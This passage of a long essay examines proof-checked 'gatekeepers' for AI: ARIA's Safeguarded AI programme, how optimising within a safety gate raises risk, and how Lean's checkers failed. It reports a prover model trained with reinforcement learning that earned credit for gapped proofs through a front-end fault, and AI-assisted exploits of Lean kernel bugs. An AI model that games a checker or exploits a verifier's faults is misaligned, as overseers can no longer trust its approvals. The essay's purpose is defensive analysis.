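Confidence in the specification and the world model also rests on beliefs and evidence, and an adversary can target those too. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, later made a slightly weaker claim. They accept bounds on probability where a full proof is infeasible, and allow that researchers might get guarantees another way, such as by extracting a readable policy from a neural network and proving properties of it directly.

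### ARIA's attempt to build a gatekeeper

The largest test of the idea was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first director, Dalrymple, planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted workflow that lets an autonomous system operate only after a checker has verified the system's safety certificate.

The programme had three strands. The first would build the languages and software for writing world models, specifications and certificates. The second would adapt frontier AI models to help write them, and train controllers that could pass the check. The third would apply the results to an area such as an electricity grid, a supply chain or clinical trials, and show that they performed better and were more robust than existing practice.

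Dalrymple also hoped that rival AI developers would agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. In his simplified game-theoretic model, such an agreement could be rational, depending on how long the developers had to wait and how much value they gave up. He aimed for a path that took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

By April 2025 nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the programme's teams interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

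Dalrymple later stopped the machine-learning strand, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, he explained that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought that many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA later cancelled the main funding call for physical applications as well because, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Open availability is a serious problem for any gatekeeper, because a gatekeeper restrains only the AI placed behind it, and people can run an openly available model without one.

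Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. In her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools and conceded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

At the start of December 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects' aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call, which had a deadline at the end of October, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice adds that a "red team" would attack the products with AI tools. ARIA's *Funded projects*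 page lists some of the theory projects as closed and others as continuing. The programme ends in late 2027.

ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress, not because a gatekeeper had failed, so the change isn't evidence against the gatekeeper design. But the new projects will mostly test proofs about software and hardware, where the world model can be fairly small. The cancelled call would have tested whether a gatekeeper works for a system that acts on a grid or a supply chain, which is more doubtful.

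### A gate or a score

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. How hard the AI optimizes against those is partly a design choice.

A verifier can serve as a gate, passing every schedule whose proved probability of a blackout is below the limit. The same verifier can also serve as a score, ranking schedules by proved value while the AI looks for the best one. davidad's function $J$ was a score, but the 2024 definition is a gate. Dalrymple and colleagues insist that a specification have an upper limit, so that a system can satisfy it completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure".

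That removes one source of pressure, but hardly anyone wants a grid schedule that is merely safe. They want a cheap one. The obvious design is therefore to have the AI find the cheapest schedule that passes:

$$\max_{p}\ U(p) \quad \text{subject to } p \text{ passing the gate},$$

where $U$ measures how useful the plan $p$ is. The gate is still a gate, but the agent is again searching for an extreme.

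An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 1 in every 10,000 passing plans is bad, meaning that it has a valid proof and would still do serious harm. If plans arrive in random order and the system carries out the first that passes, the risk is 0.01%. Now suppose that the agent collects 100,000 independent passing plans and ranks them by an objective that puts every bad plan above every good one. The chance that at least one bad plan is available, and so gets chosen, is

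$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{100{,}000} \approx 99.995\%.$$

| Passing plans compared | Risk if the objective is unrelated to badness | Risk if the objective favours every bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 99.995% |

The gate is equally good in every row. The rows differ in how many plans the agent compares and by what criterion.

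The right-hand column is a worst case, and the risk is lower if the scoring favors bad plans less strongly. Suppose usefulness scores follow a bell curve, and bad plans score one standard deviation higher on average than good ones. The highest-scoring of 100,000 plans is then bad about 0.5% of the time, which is fifty times the base rate but still low. If bad plans score three standard deviations higher, it is bad a little over half the time.

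Usefulness tends to go with badness mostly because precautions make plans less useful. Suppose the specification for the grid omits a limit on how hot the transformers may run. Schedules that overheat them can use cheaper power stations, so ranking by cost moves those schedules towards the top. Mistakes in the world model have the same effect. If the model underestimates a danger, a plan that runs into it can look safe and rank above a more expensive plan that avoids it, so the optimizer's curse also applies inside the permitted set.

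The agent also has a reason to use up all the risk the specification allows. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and safety costs money, the cheapest passing plan will usually have a proved risk just under 1 in 10,000. An error in the model is then more likely to put the actual risk over the limit than it would be for a plan with a wide margin.

One remedy is to bound the usefulness objective as well. For example, the operator asks for a schedule that costs less than £2 million and accepts the first one that passes the gate and meets the target. This works only if the target is reasonably easy, because a demanding target selects among plans much as a ranking does. In the worst case above, if every bad plan meets the target but only 1 good plan in 10,000 does, about half the plans that qualify are bad.

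Shorter horizons help because they leave fewer plans to compare. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans but only 100 two-step plans. If we treat those plans as independent and all of them pass, the worst-case risk falls from 99.995% to 1%. An agent that covers ten steps by making five separate two-step choices would have a total risk of about 5%, whereas one search over all ten-step plans would be almost certain to find a bad one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar limit on deployment, in which the system runs for a fixed period and then shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The drawback is that these checks can miss harm that builds up slowly. A schedule that damages a transformer slightly every hour may pass every hourly inspection.

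A small set of possible actions has the same advantage. The proposals are most convincing for devices with this property, which leave an agent few loopholes to exploit. Dalrymple and colleagues list machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

People can also improve the specification. If only 1 passing plan in 10 billion were bad, an agent that ranked 100,000 of them by the worst possible objective would still have only a 0.001% chance of choosing a bad one. But nobody knows how to measure that fraction for a real specification, and bad plans pass because the people who wrote it missed something.

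### The price of refusing good plans

A gate that requires proof will reject many safe plans. Sometimes the AI will fail to find a proof before the deadline even though one exists. Better theorem provers will make this rarer, but they will not help when a plan is safe in reality but unsafe in the world model, which is likely to happen often if the modellers are careful.

People are the clearest case. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. This is a sensible way to handle ignorance, but it can quickly rule out useful actions. If the model for a self-driving car allows any pedestrian to step off any kerb at any moment, the car can prove its plan safe only if it crawls or stays parked. Excluding the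 stranger behaviour from the model lets the car drive normally, but the proof then doesn't cover pedestrians who behave that way.

There is little evidence on how often a working gate would refuse good plans, and the rate would surely vary a lot between a firewall and a hospital. But the sample specification shows why a designer could overlook the harm such refusals cause. It counts only people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing, so doing nothing always passes, with a harm probability of exactly zero. If the gate refuses a treatment plan that would save a thousand patients because the AI can't prove it safe, the patients die and the system still meets its specification.

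"Ultimately, it does not matter how safe a system is", Dalrymple wrote, unless people will accept it in place of less safe alternatives. A hospital or grid operator whose gate keeps blocking good plans can switch to a competitor's ungated AI. It can also keep the gate and loosen the specification, for example by raising the permitted risk, deleting an unlikely scenario from the world model or narrowing the definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that costs will fall because people can reuse a good specification and a good verification method for each new AI system. Reuse should make proofs cheaper, but it would not stop a cautious model from ruling out good plans.

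Loosening the gate can undo much of what it achieved. Suppose loosening raises the share of bad plans among those that pass from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. For an agent that compares 1,000 passing plans by the worst-case objective, the risk of choosing a bad one rises from 9.5% to 63%.

People also tend to notice the refusals they lose the most from, which are usually refusals of the AI's most attractive plans. A plan can be attractive because it skips a precaution that the rule blocking it was there to enforce. When people relax the rule to allow such a plan, they are in effect helping the AI find a way around the precaution. This can happen without the AI persuading anyone, as long as it keeps proposing profitable plans that fail the safety check.

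The proposals do have safeguards against this. In Dalrymple's workflow, people review every change to the world model or the specification, and groups of stakeholders deliberate about which risks are acceptable. Tegmark and Omohundro would add formal rules for changing the rules, such as a voting procedure built into secure hardware. These measures make a hasty or secret change difficult, but they are less useful when a majority has seen the gate block many good plans and votes to relax it.

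## Checking the proof without trusting whoever wrote it

Every design so far depends on a proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof. But Lean's kernel is a program, so it could have a bug that makes it accept one.

A single bug in the checker can be enough to let an actor prove anything, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the checker accepts both A and not-A. If A is true, then "A or B" is true for any B. But not-A rules out A, so B must be true. B might be "2 + 2 = 5" or "this schedule will never cause a blackout". An actor that can prove one falsehood can therefore get every plan approved, whereas a learned grader that wildly overrates one plan may still score the next one reasonably.

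### From a text file to a verdict

A Lean proof starts as a source file of definitions, theorem statements and instructions for proving them, called tactics. Lean's front end turns the file into complete expressions in the kernel's logic through elaboration, which includes interpreting the notation and running the tactics. The kernel checks these expressions, and Lean stores them in compiled files. A separate program can then export the stored definitions and proofs as plain data, which other checkers can read without running any of the author's code.

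Elaboration is hard to secure because a source file can change how it works. Mathematicians use this to add their own notation and tactics, but the added code can do whatever other programs on the computer can do. A malicious file might change the meaning of a symbol in the theorem, add a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking it, or tamper with the copy of Lean that is supposed to check the file.

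The guidance from Lean's developers therefore separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category, which is right for a gate meant to avoid trusting the AI. The guidance then describes four checks of increasing strength.

| Check | What it adds | What users must still trust |
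|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of the statement | The authors of every imported file, and any axioms they added |
| List of axioms | The proof has no hidden gaps or extra assumptions | The honesty of those authors |
| lean4checker | A second run of the stored proofs through the kernel | The format of the stored files, and that no author is very cunning |
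| Comparator with several kernels | A match with a trusted statement, and agreement between kernels | The trusted statement, the logic, Comparator and its sandbox, and that the kernels share no bug |

Listing the axioms exposes gaps because Lean records an axiom whenever an author writes "sorry" in place of a missing step. The list also shows when a proof relied on running compiled code, which adds the compiler to what users must trust. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a fault there, and the extra axiom appeared in the list.

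### A model that learned to lose its theorems

In spring 2025 DeepSeek published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. At least three of them proved nothing. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark of formalized mathematics, and two were for Putnam competition problems.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, traced these proofs to a fault in the front end of Lean 4.9.0. Each proof contained a gap. In certain circumstances the front end did not report such a gap, and it also did not record the theorem or send it to the kernel. DeepSeek had relied on the front end to report errors, and the front end reported none.

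The kernel made no mistake, because it never received the theorems. Running lean4checker alone wouldn't have helped, since there was no stored theorem for it to check. Asking Lean for the axioms behind each theorem would have exposed the problem at once, because Lean would have returned an error that no such theorem existed. Newer versions of Lean had already fixed the fault, though Rute did not know whether anyone had noticed it before.

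As with GenProg's empty list, these proofs required no intention to deceive, because training rewarded whatever the checking software accepted. Rute pointed out that nobody outside DeepSeek had seen the model's reasoning, in which the model might have treated the gap as an ordinary step. GasStationManager (2025) argued more generally in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that such training rewards a model for breaking the checker and doesn't alert its developers when the model succeeds.

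GasStationManager's remedy was to mix statements known to be false into the training problems. If the model "proves" one, the checker must be faulty. But as Rute objected, a model may not attempt an obviously false statement, and it may still exploit the same fault on a plausible one. Also, if developers discard every model that "proves" a known false statement, they may end up with models that avoid those statements but exploit the checker on others.

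The episode supports Turner's expectation that search will find a grader's errors, but it is weak evidence about kernels because DeepSeek had left out a routine check that would have prevented it.

### Five ways to prove a falsehood

Stronger evidence came in 2026, when people began using AI models to attack the kernels. In March a researcher working with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq, and none in Lean's official kernel.

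Lean's clean record lasted about four months. On 22 July its developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to cheat, so the bug made little practical difference.

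The next bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, an independent checker by Chris Bailey. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The disproof was a deliberate demonstration of a kernel bug, so it is not a case of a model cheating unprompted.

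The bug concerned inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel did not check part of one complicated kind of inductive definition, which made it possible to prove a false statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the exploit worked even under Comparator, the most secure method Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs.

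nanoda did check the part that the official kernel missed, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug. The proof put an expression that exploited nanoda's bug exactly where the official kernel wasn't looking. Lean's developers described this in an account quoted by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Another person had reported the nanoda bug, and its developer had fixed it a week before anyone reported the Lean one. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

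Three more ways to prove a falsehood followed in August, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who found them with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the fixes:

- The kernel saved the results of earlier comparisons in a way that could change its answer to a later one. An OpenAI agent turned this into two different exploits, and nanoda catches both.
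- A test for whether an expression was a proposition answered "no" when it should have rejected the expression as malformed. nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too.
- A counter that Lean uses to manage memory could overflow. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could corrupt the kernel's data and obtain a proof of a falsehood.

The same release replaced an arithmetic library whose older versions could produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean's official Linux builds had been using one of those versions.

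In about a month in the summer of 2026, searches of Lean's kernel found five ways to get past it, though it is probably the most closely examined part of Lean. These reports don't show that the kernel had got worse. More capable models were searching it at people's request, which is close to the situation in Turner's argument, where a capable actor studies its grader and looks for errors.

The three August exploits also took more work than attacking a learned grader. Each required a deliberately constructed input that nobody would produce by writing ordinary Lean code.

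### Comparing a proof with a trusted statement

The Lean FRO, the organisation behind Lean, developed Comparator, which removes the need to trust the author's source code. Henrik Böving, who wrote it, explained the design in *FRO's new verifier*, a discussion that Rute (2025) started. Users trust a "challenge" file and assume the "solution" file may be "arbitrarily evil".

Someone trustworthy first writes the challenge, which states the theorem and leaves a gap for the proof. The AI submits a solution that states the same theorem with a proof. Comparator processes the solution inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop the code from affecting anything outside it, and exports the result as plain data. It then checks that the theorem and every definition used to state it match the challenge exactly, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof.

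The code for these checks, excluding the surrounding security measures, was only 176 lines long in October 2025. The checks also catch the DeepSeek fault, because if the front end loses a theorem, that theorem will be missing from the exported data and the solution will fail.

Comparator doesn't check whether the challenge states the intended problem, which is a separate issue. It is also not enough on its own when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Lean's *Comparator* gives the example of a challenge to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. A solver can define its answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for every problem of this kind.

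Speed is another limitation. Böving reported that one check took 20 seconds on a single processor core, and guessed that training an AI would need checks of about a second or less. Jannis Limperg, another participant, explained that expensive processors sit idle while the checker runs. So developers have a financial reason to train models against a faster, weaker check and use the slow one only for final results. Rute wanted a fast tool that shared as much as possible with the official one, and warned that without it developers would unknowingly train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean's front end. A gate can take 20 seconds to check an important plan, but the AI submitting the plan may have learned during training to defeat a weaker checker.

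### What a second kernel catches

Comparator can pass the same exported proof to several kernels and require all of them to accept it. An attacker then has to find an invalid proof that every kernel accepts. The faults from 2025 and 2026 show how much this helps.

| Fault | Comparator with the official kernel | With nanoda added | With Lean4Lean added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end loses the theorem (2025) | Caught | Caught | Caught |
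| Hostile program beside the kernel (July 2026) | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Unchecked part of an inductive type (July 2026) | Missed | Caught only by an up-to-date version | Missed |
| Saved comparisons change later answers (August 2026) | Missed | Caught | Not reported |
| Faulty test for propositions (August 2026) | Missed | Missed | Probably caught |
| Memory counter overflows (August 2026) | Missed | Caught | Not reported |

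Each column adds one checker to Comparator and the official kernel. The first row is hypothetical, because Comparator did not exist when DeepSeek published its proofs. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean, Carneiro's checker written in Lean, did not have the faulty test for propositions, so the table uses "probably caught".

The table supports using extra kernels, but it also shows that they are not fully independent. Lean4Lean missed the bug behind the Collatz proof because Carneiro derived its code directly from the official kernel, and the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the two probably share other bugs. Lean4Lean also runs on Lean's runtime, the layer with the faulty memory counter.

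This dependence makes it more likely that all the kernels are vulnerable to the same attacker. Suppose each of three kernels has a 10% chance of containing a fault that the attacker can exploit. If the faults are independent, the chance that all three are vulnerable is 0.1%. If one kernel is a copy that always shares another's faults, the chance is 1%, the same as with two independent kernels. The attacker must still combine the exploits in a single proof, but Kumar showed that this is possible.

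By November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, listed 36 checkers and variants, including ones written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. It ran them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one invalid proof. The official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean accepted none, though Lean4Lean rejected seven of the valid proofs.

Even if the 97 invalid proofs were a random sample, a checker that rejected all of them could still accept up to about 3% of invalid proofs. They are not a random sample, and an attacker will look for the kind of proof that the tests leave out.

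Two checkers can disagree without either being wrong. The Arena includes 30 unusual cases where a checker is allowed to either accept or reject the proof. Nobody knows of a way to use these cases to prove a falsehood, but they show that some details of Lean's rules are not settled.

### Proving the checker correct

A more ambitious defence than testing is to write the logic's rules as a mathematical definition and prove that the checker accepts only what those rules allow. Lean now comes with two kernels that its developers call verified, con-leche and con-ron, and the partially verified Lean4Lean. In the Arena, con-leche accepted no invalid proofs, but it declined to judge three invalid proofs and six valid ones.

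Work on verifying Lean4Lean has already exposed one soundness bug, which Carneiro and his collaborators fixed. But the Collatz bug was in the code that handles inductive types, one of the last parts of Lean4Lean still to be verified, so the partial verification could not have caught it. A complete verification should have caught it, because the correctness proof would have failed at the missing check.

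Candle, which Kumar helped to write, shows that a proof checker can be completely verified. It checks proofs in the simpler logic of HOL Light, another proof assistant, and its developers proved it correct down to the machine code. It would have avoided all of Lean's 2026 kernel bugs because it doesn't use Lean's kernel. But it can't check a Lean proof until somebody translates the proof into HOL Light's logic, and the translation has to preserve the theorem's meaning.

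A verified checker still relies on the hardware and the logic. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so even with a proof that the checker follows the rules, we still need some confidence in the rules. This is a small worry compared with the bugs above. Lean's developers classed the Collatz bug as an error in the program, not in the underlying theory.

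### Fewer lines or more kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, asked a more basic question about the Collatz episode in his Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* He noted that nanoda had missed the error too. He was careful not to gloat, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

Isabelle belongs to a tradition that goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a system Robin Milner and colleagues built in the 1970s. Paulson's history, *50 years of proof assistants*, describes such systems as programs with a separate proof kernel, written in a form of the language ML. Only the kernel can create a theorem, so the rest of the system has to call it to carry out each step, much as Lean's tactics do.

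Isabelle and Lean differ in how much their kernels contain. In Isabelle's usual logic, code outside the kernel builds inductive types from simpler parts and proves that they behave correctly, so a bug in this code normally makes a proof fail. Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself, and a bug there can make it accept a proof of a false statement. Under the LCF approach, the mistake behind the Collatz "disproof" would have been outside the kernel, in code that doesn't need to be trusted.

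Lean's developers drew a different lesson and announced that they would invest in more testing and more independent kernels. They think checking with a second kernel still works, because Kumar needed two separate bugs in two programs, and one of them was already fixed. This is fair, but within a month a single exploit of the faulty test for propositions had got past both kernels.

A smaller kernel seems the better long-term answer to faults in the logic, because it has less code that could be wrong. A second kernel may well be wrong in the same place as the first, especially if its author found the same rules confusing. But a small kernel would not have prevented the memory fault or the errors in the arithmetic library, which lay beneath the logic. Using kernels with different programming languages and runtimes does help with faults of that kind.

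The two approaches are starting to be combined. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO wrote lean-inductive-models, a checker that takes a step towards translating Lean's inductive types into simpler constructions before checking them. It catches both exploits that OpenAI's agent built from the saved comparisons. In the Arena, it rejected all 97 invalid proofs, accepted all 150 valid ones, and took only about 7% longer than the official kernel to check mathlib.

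### Can a checker run out of faults?

Turner forecast that nobody will build a grader that withstands a capable search. In 2026, Lean's official kernel did not withstand one. But it matters a lot whether each exploit leaves fewer for the next attacker to find.

Imagine a kernel with 20 exploitable faults, in which each month's search finds and fixes a fifth of those that remain. After $t$ months the expected number left is

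$$20 \times 0.8^t,$$

which is about 1.4 after a year and 0.1 after two. The numbers are invented, and the hardest faults will take longer to find. But there is a limit to how many faults a fixed program can have, and a repair stays in place for every later proof.

The program has to stay unchanged, however. If the developers introduce a new fault every two months, the expected number of faults settles at about 2.5 rather than zero. Repairs can also be incomplete. After Lean's developers corrected the faulty test for propositions, they found a copy of the old version in another part of the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists additional checks meant to catch a whole class of errors, including one that re-examines rules the kernel generates for itself. Verification goes further because developers can require a new proof of correctness after every change.

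Learned graders have not tended to run out of faults in the same way. Developers can train a network on the inputs that fooled it, but this adjusts the whole network and doesn't guarantee correct answers on untried inputs. Researchers at FAR AI tested three ways of hardening KataGo, a superhuman Go program, against strategies that reliably beat it. Some of the defences stopped the known strategies, but none withstood newly trained opponents.

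A small test from May 2025 shows the difference on Lean proofs. GasStationManager gave one of DeepSeek's false proofs to two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and asked them to judge it without using Lean. Both noticed the gap, but o3 also reported nonexistent errors, Opus 4 missed some real ones, and both rejected another DeepSeek proof that was valid. Newer models would probably do better. A developer could correct a model's mistakes on these two proofs, but would have no way to establish that it judged every other proof correctly. Someone can try to prove that a kernel accepts only valid proofs, because that property has an exact meaning.

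So the fifth premise of Turner's argument is probably false for proof checkers in the long run, but it was true of Lean's official kernel in the summer of 2026. For mathematics, the difference may not matter much, because anyone can run an old proof through a repaired kernel and withdraw the theorem if the proof fails. People can also read a suspicious proof, although that is harder with one as long as Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Trail of Bits put at 13 million lines.

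There is less room for error when a proof checker is used to approve actions. Lean's developers released a fix for the Collatz bug an hour after receiving the report, but three days after Kumar published the proof. A power company that had already carried out a schedule because of such a proof could not undo it. For irreversible plans, an operator would do better to require a verified kernel and several unrelated ones, keep them all up to date, and leave some time between the verdict and the action.

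## Checking that the formal statement is the intended one

Comparator can confirm that an AI has proved exactly the statement in a trusted file, but it does not check whether the file contains the right statement. In *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, Miranda (2026) argues that once a proof is formal, only the choice of statement still needs a judge, and that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

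Mathematics is a good field for finding out how often a formal statement differs from the intended one, because the two are most likely to match there. Mathematicians define their terms carefully, and when a problem is ambiguous, someone can sometimes ask the person who posed it. AI systems have also attempted hundreds of unsolved problems in Lean, and experts have examined many of the resulting proofs.

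Many of these problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of those.

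### A true theorem that nobody meant

A misformalization is a formal statement whose meaning differs from what its author intended. Lean's conventions cause many of them. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, even when ordinary arithmetic has no answer. In the natural numbers, which have no negatives, 5 − 7 is 0. Dividing by zero also gives 0.

These conventions don't make the logic inconsistent, but they can change what a statement means. Suppose somebody wants to ask whether any whole number stays the same when you subtract 1 from it. The answer should be no. But Lean accepts this:

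```
theorem unchanged : ∃ n : ℕ, n - 1 = n := ⟨0, rfl⟩
```

The part before `:=` states that such a natural number exists. The part after it is the proof, which uses the number 0. Both sides are then equal, because 0 − 1 is 0. Lean can similarly prove that some real number $x$ satisfies $1/x = 0$, because $x = 0$ does. The kernel correctly accepts both proofs, because both statements are true under Lean's definitions of subtraction and division.

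*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes real cases from a public collection of Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains. Its 7,559 statements include 1,642 open conjectures and 2,923 solved problems, and the rest are mostly small tests of the definitions. One definition was meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as $3x^2 + x + 5$. But in Lean a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of $x$, and those above its degree are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any theorem that began "for every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been true automatically, just as the empty list was automatically in order.

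A single missing word can do the same. Erdős Problem 128 is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It asks whether a graph must contain a triangle if every "induced subgraph" on at least half of its points has many lines. An induced subgraph keeps all the lines between the chosen points, whereas an ordinary subgraph may leave some out. Bloom's website originally omitted "induced". Every graph has subgraphs with no lines, so no graph could satisfy the condition, and the statement was trivially true. With the word restored, the problem is hard enough that Bloom later chose it for a test of the most difficult open Erdős problems.

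### Where the faults come from

Firsching and colleagues sort misformalizations into three levels, by whether the error is in the translation into Lean, in something left implicit in the original text, or in the original text itself. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations.

| Level | Type of fault | What goes wrong | Cases fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean reads the symbols differently, for example because of misplaced brackets | 9 |
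| Translation | Semantic | The author overlooks a Lean convention, such as 5 − 7 = 0 | 103 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The formal version drops a condition or confuses "for every" with "there is" | 140 |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The text leaves out a condition that experts take for granted | 23 |
| Source | Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it, often through a typo | 15 |
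| Source | Mathematical | The original text contains a mathematical mistake | 1 |

About 87% of the fixed cases were translation faults. Someone who knows Lean well can find these by comparing the formal statement with the text. That comparison will not reveal a source fault, in which the formal statement matches the text but the text is wrong.

The one mathematical mistake in the table was in Erdős Problem 728. The task, as written, was to find whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$ such that $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, where $a$ and $b$ are both larger than $\varepsilon n$ and $a+b$ exceeds $n$ by more than $C \log n$. ($n!$ is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to $n$.) For any $\varepsilon$ below 1, setting $a = b = n$ for a large $n$ solves this trivially, because the condition becomes that $n!\,n!$ divides itself. The corrected version also limits how far $a+b$ can exceed $n$, which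 rules out this answer for large $n$.

Problem 978 took several attempts to get right. It concerns a polynomial $f$ of degree $k$ that has whole-number coefficients and does not factor into simpler polynomials. The original question was whether infinitely many values $f(n)$ are "$(k-2)$-power-free", meaning that $f(n)$ is not divisible by $p^{k-2}$ for any prime $p$. For a cubic, $k-2$ is 1, so $f(n)$ must have no prime factors at all. Only 1 and −1 qualify, and a cubic takes each of these values at most three times. The answer for cubics is therefore no, for a reason unrelated to what Erdős was asking.

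An early Lean version of the problem from Google DeepMind allowed cubics, but Google DeepMind later required the degree to be above 3 and not a power of two. The question also needs a condition that no $p^{k-2}$ divides every value of $f$, since otherwise no value could qualify. Trying to formalize the problem led people to improve the ordinary-language version too.

The best evidence of how many faults remain after the 291 fixes is an audit of 100 statements, sampled at random from those in the collection that were not open conjectures. Fourteen did not match their sources. Of these, seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the intended problem, four were impossible to prove as written, and three weakened the intended claim. Firsching and colleagues treat 14% as a lower bound.

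A prover is most likely to benefit from the three weakened statements. With a sample of 100, the true share of such statements could plausibly be from under 1% to about 8%. The four unprovable ones also matter if a system can earn credit by disproving a conjecture, because some of them may be easy to disprove.

### The easier version of Problem 124

On 30 November 2025 word spread that Aristotle, a Lean prover made by the company Harmonic, had solved Erdős Problem 124 by itself. The problem, which is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers, had been open for nearly 30 years. Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) records the reaction on a forum for Lean users. Within an hour the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the formal statement was correct.

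Bloom replied about two and a half hours later, pointing out that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version, from a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with three colleagues, apparently remained unsolved. The easier one came from two 1997 problem collections, and Bloom thought it was about as hard to solve as a competition problem. He speculated that Erdős might have misstated the problem in those collections.

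In a comment quoted on Hacker News, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis in two of three papers, which made the problem follow from a known result called Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed until Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem.

Alexeev had checked the translation, and Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes him as believing that the formal statement was faithful to the problem on Bloom's website, or slightly stronger. He may well have been right. But the website's version, which Erdős had published, lacked the same hypothesis, so comparing the Lean file with it could not have revealed the omission. Firsching and colleagues add that the Lean statement at first also contained an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

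### What AlphaProof Nexus solved

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested provers on a larger scale. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, uses Google's Gemini models to write Lean proofs and revise them in response to Lean's error messages. They ran it on all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures, and it solved nine for a few hundred dollars each. After each success, experts on the team checked that the formal statement matched the original problem.

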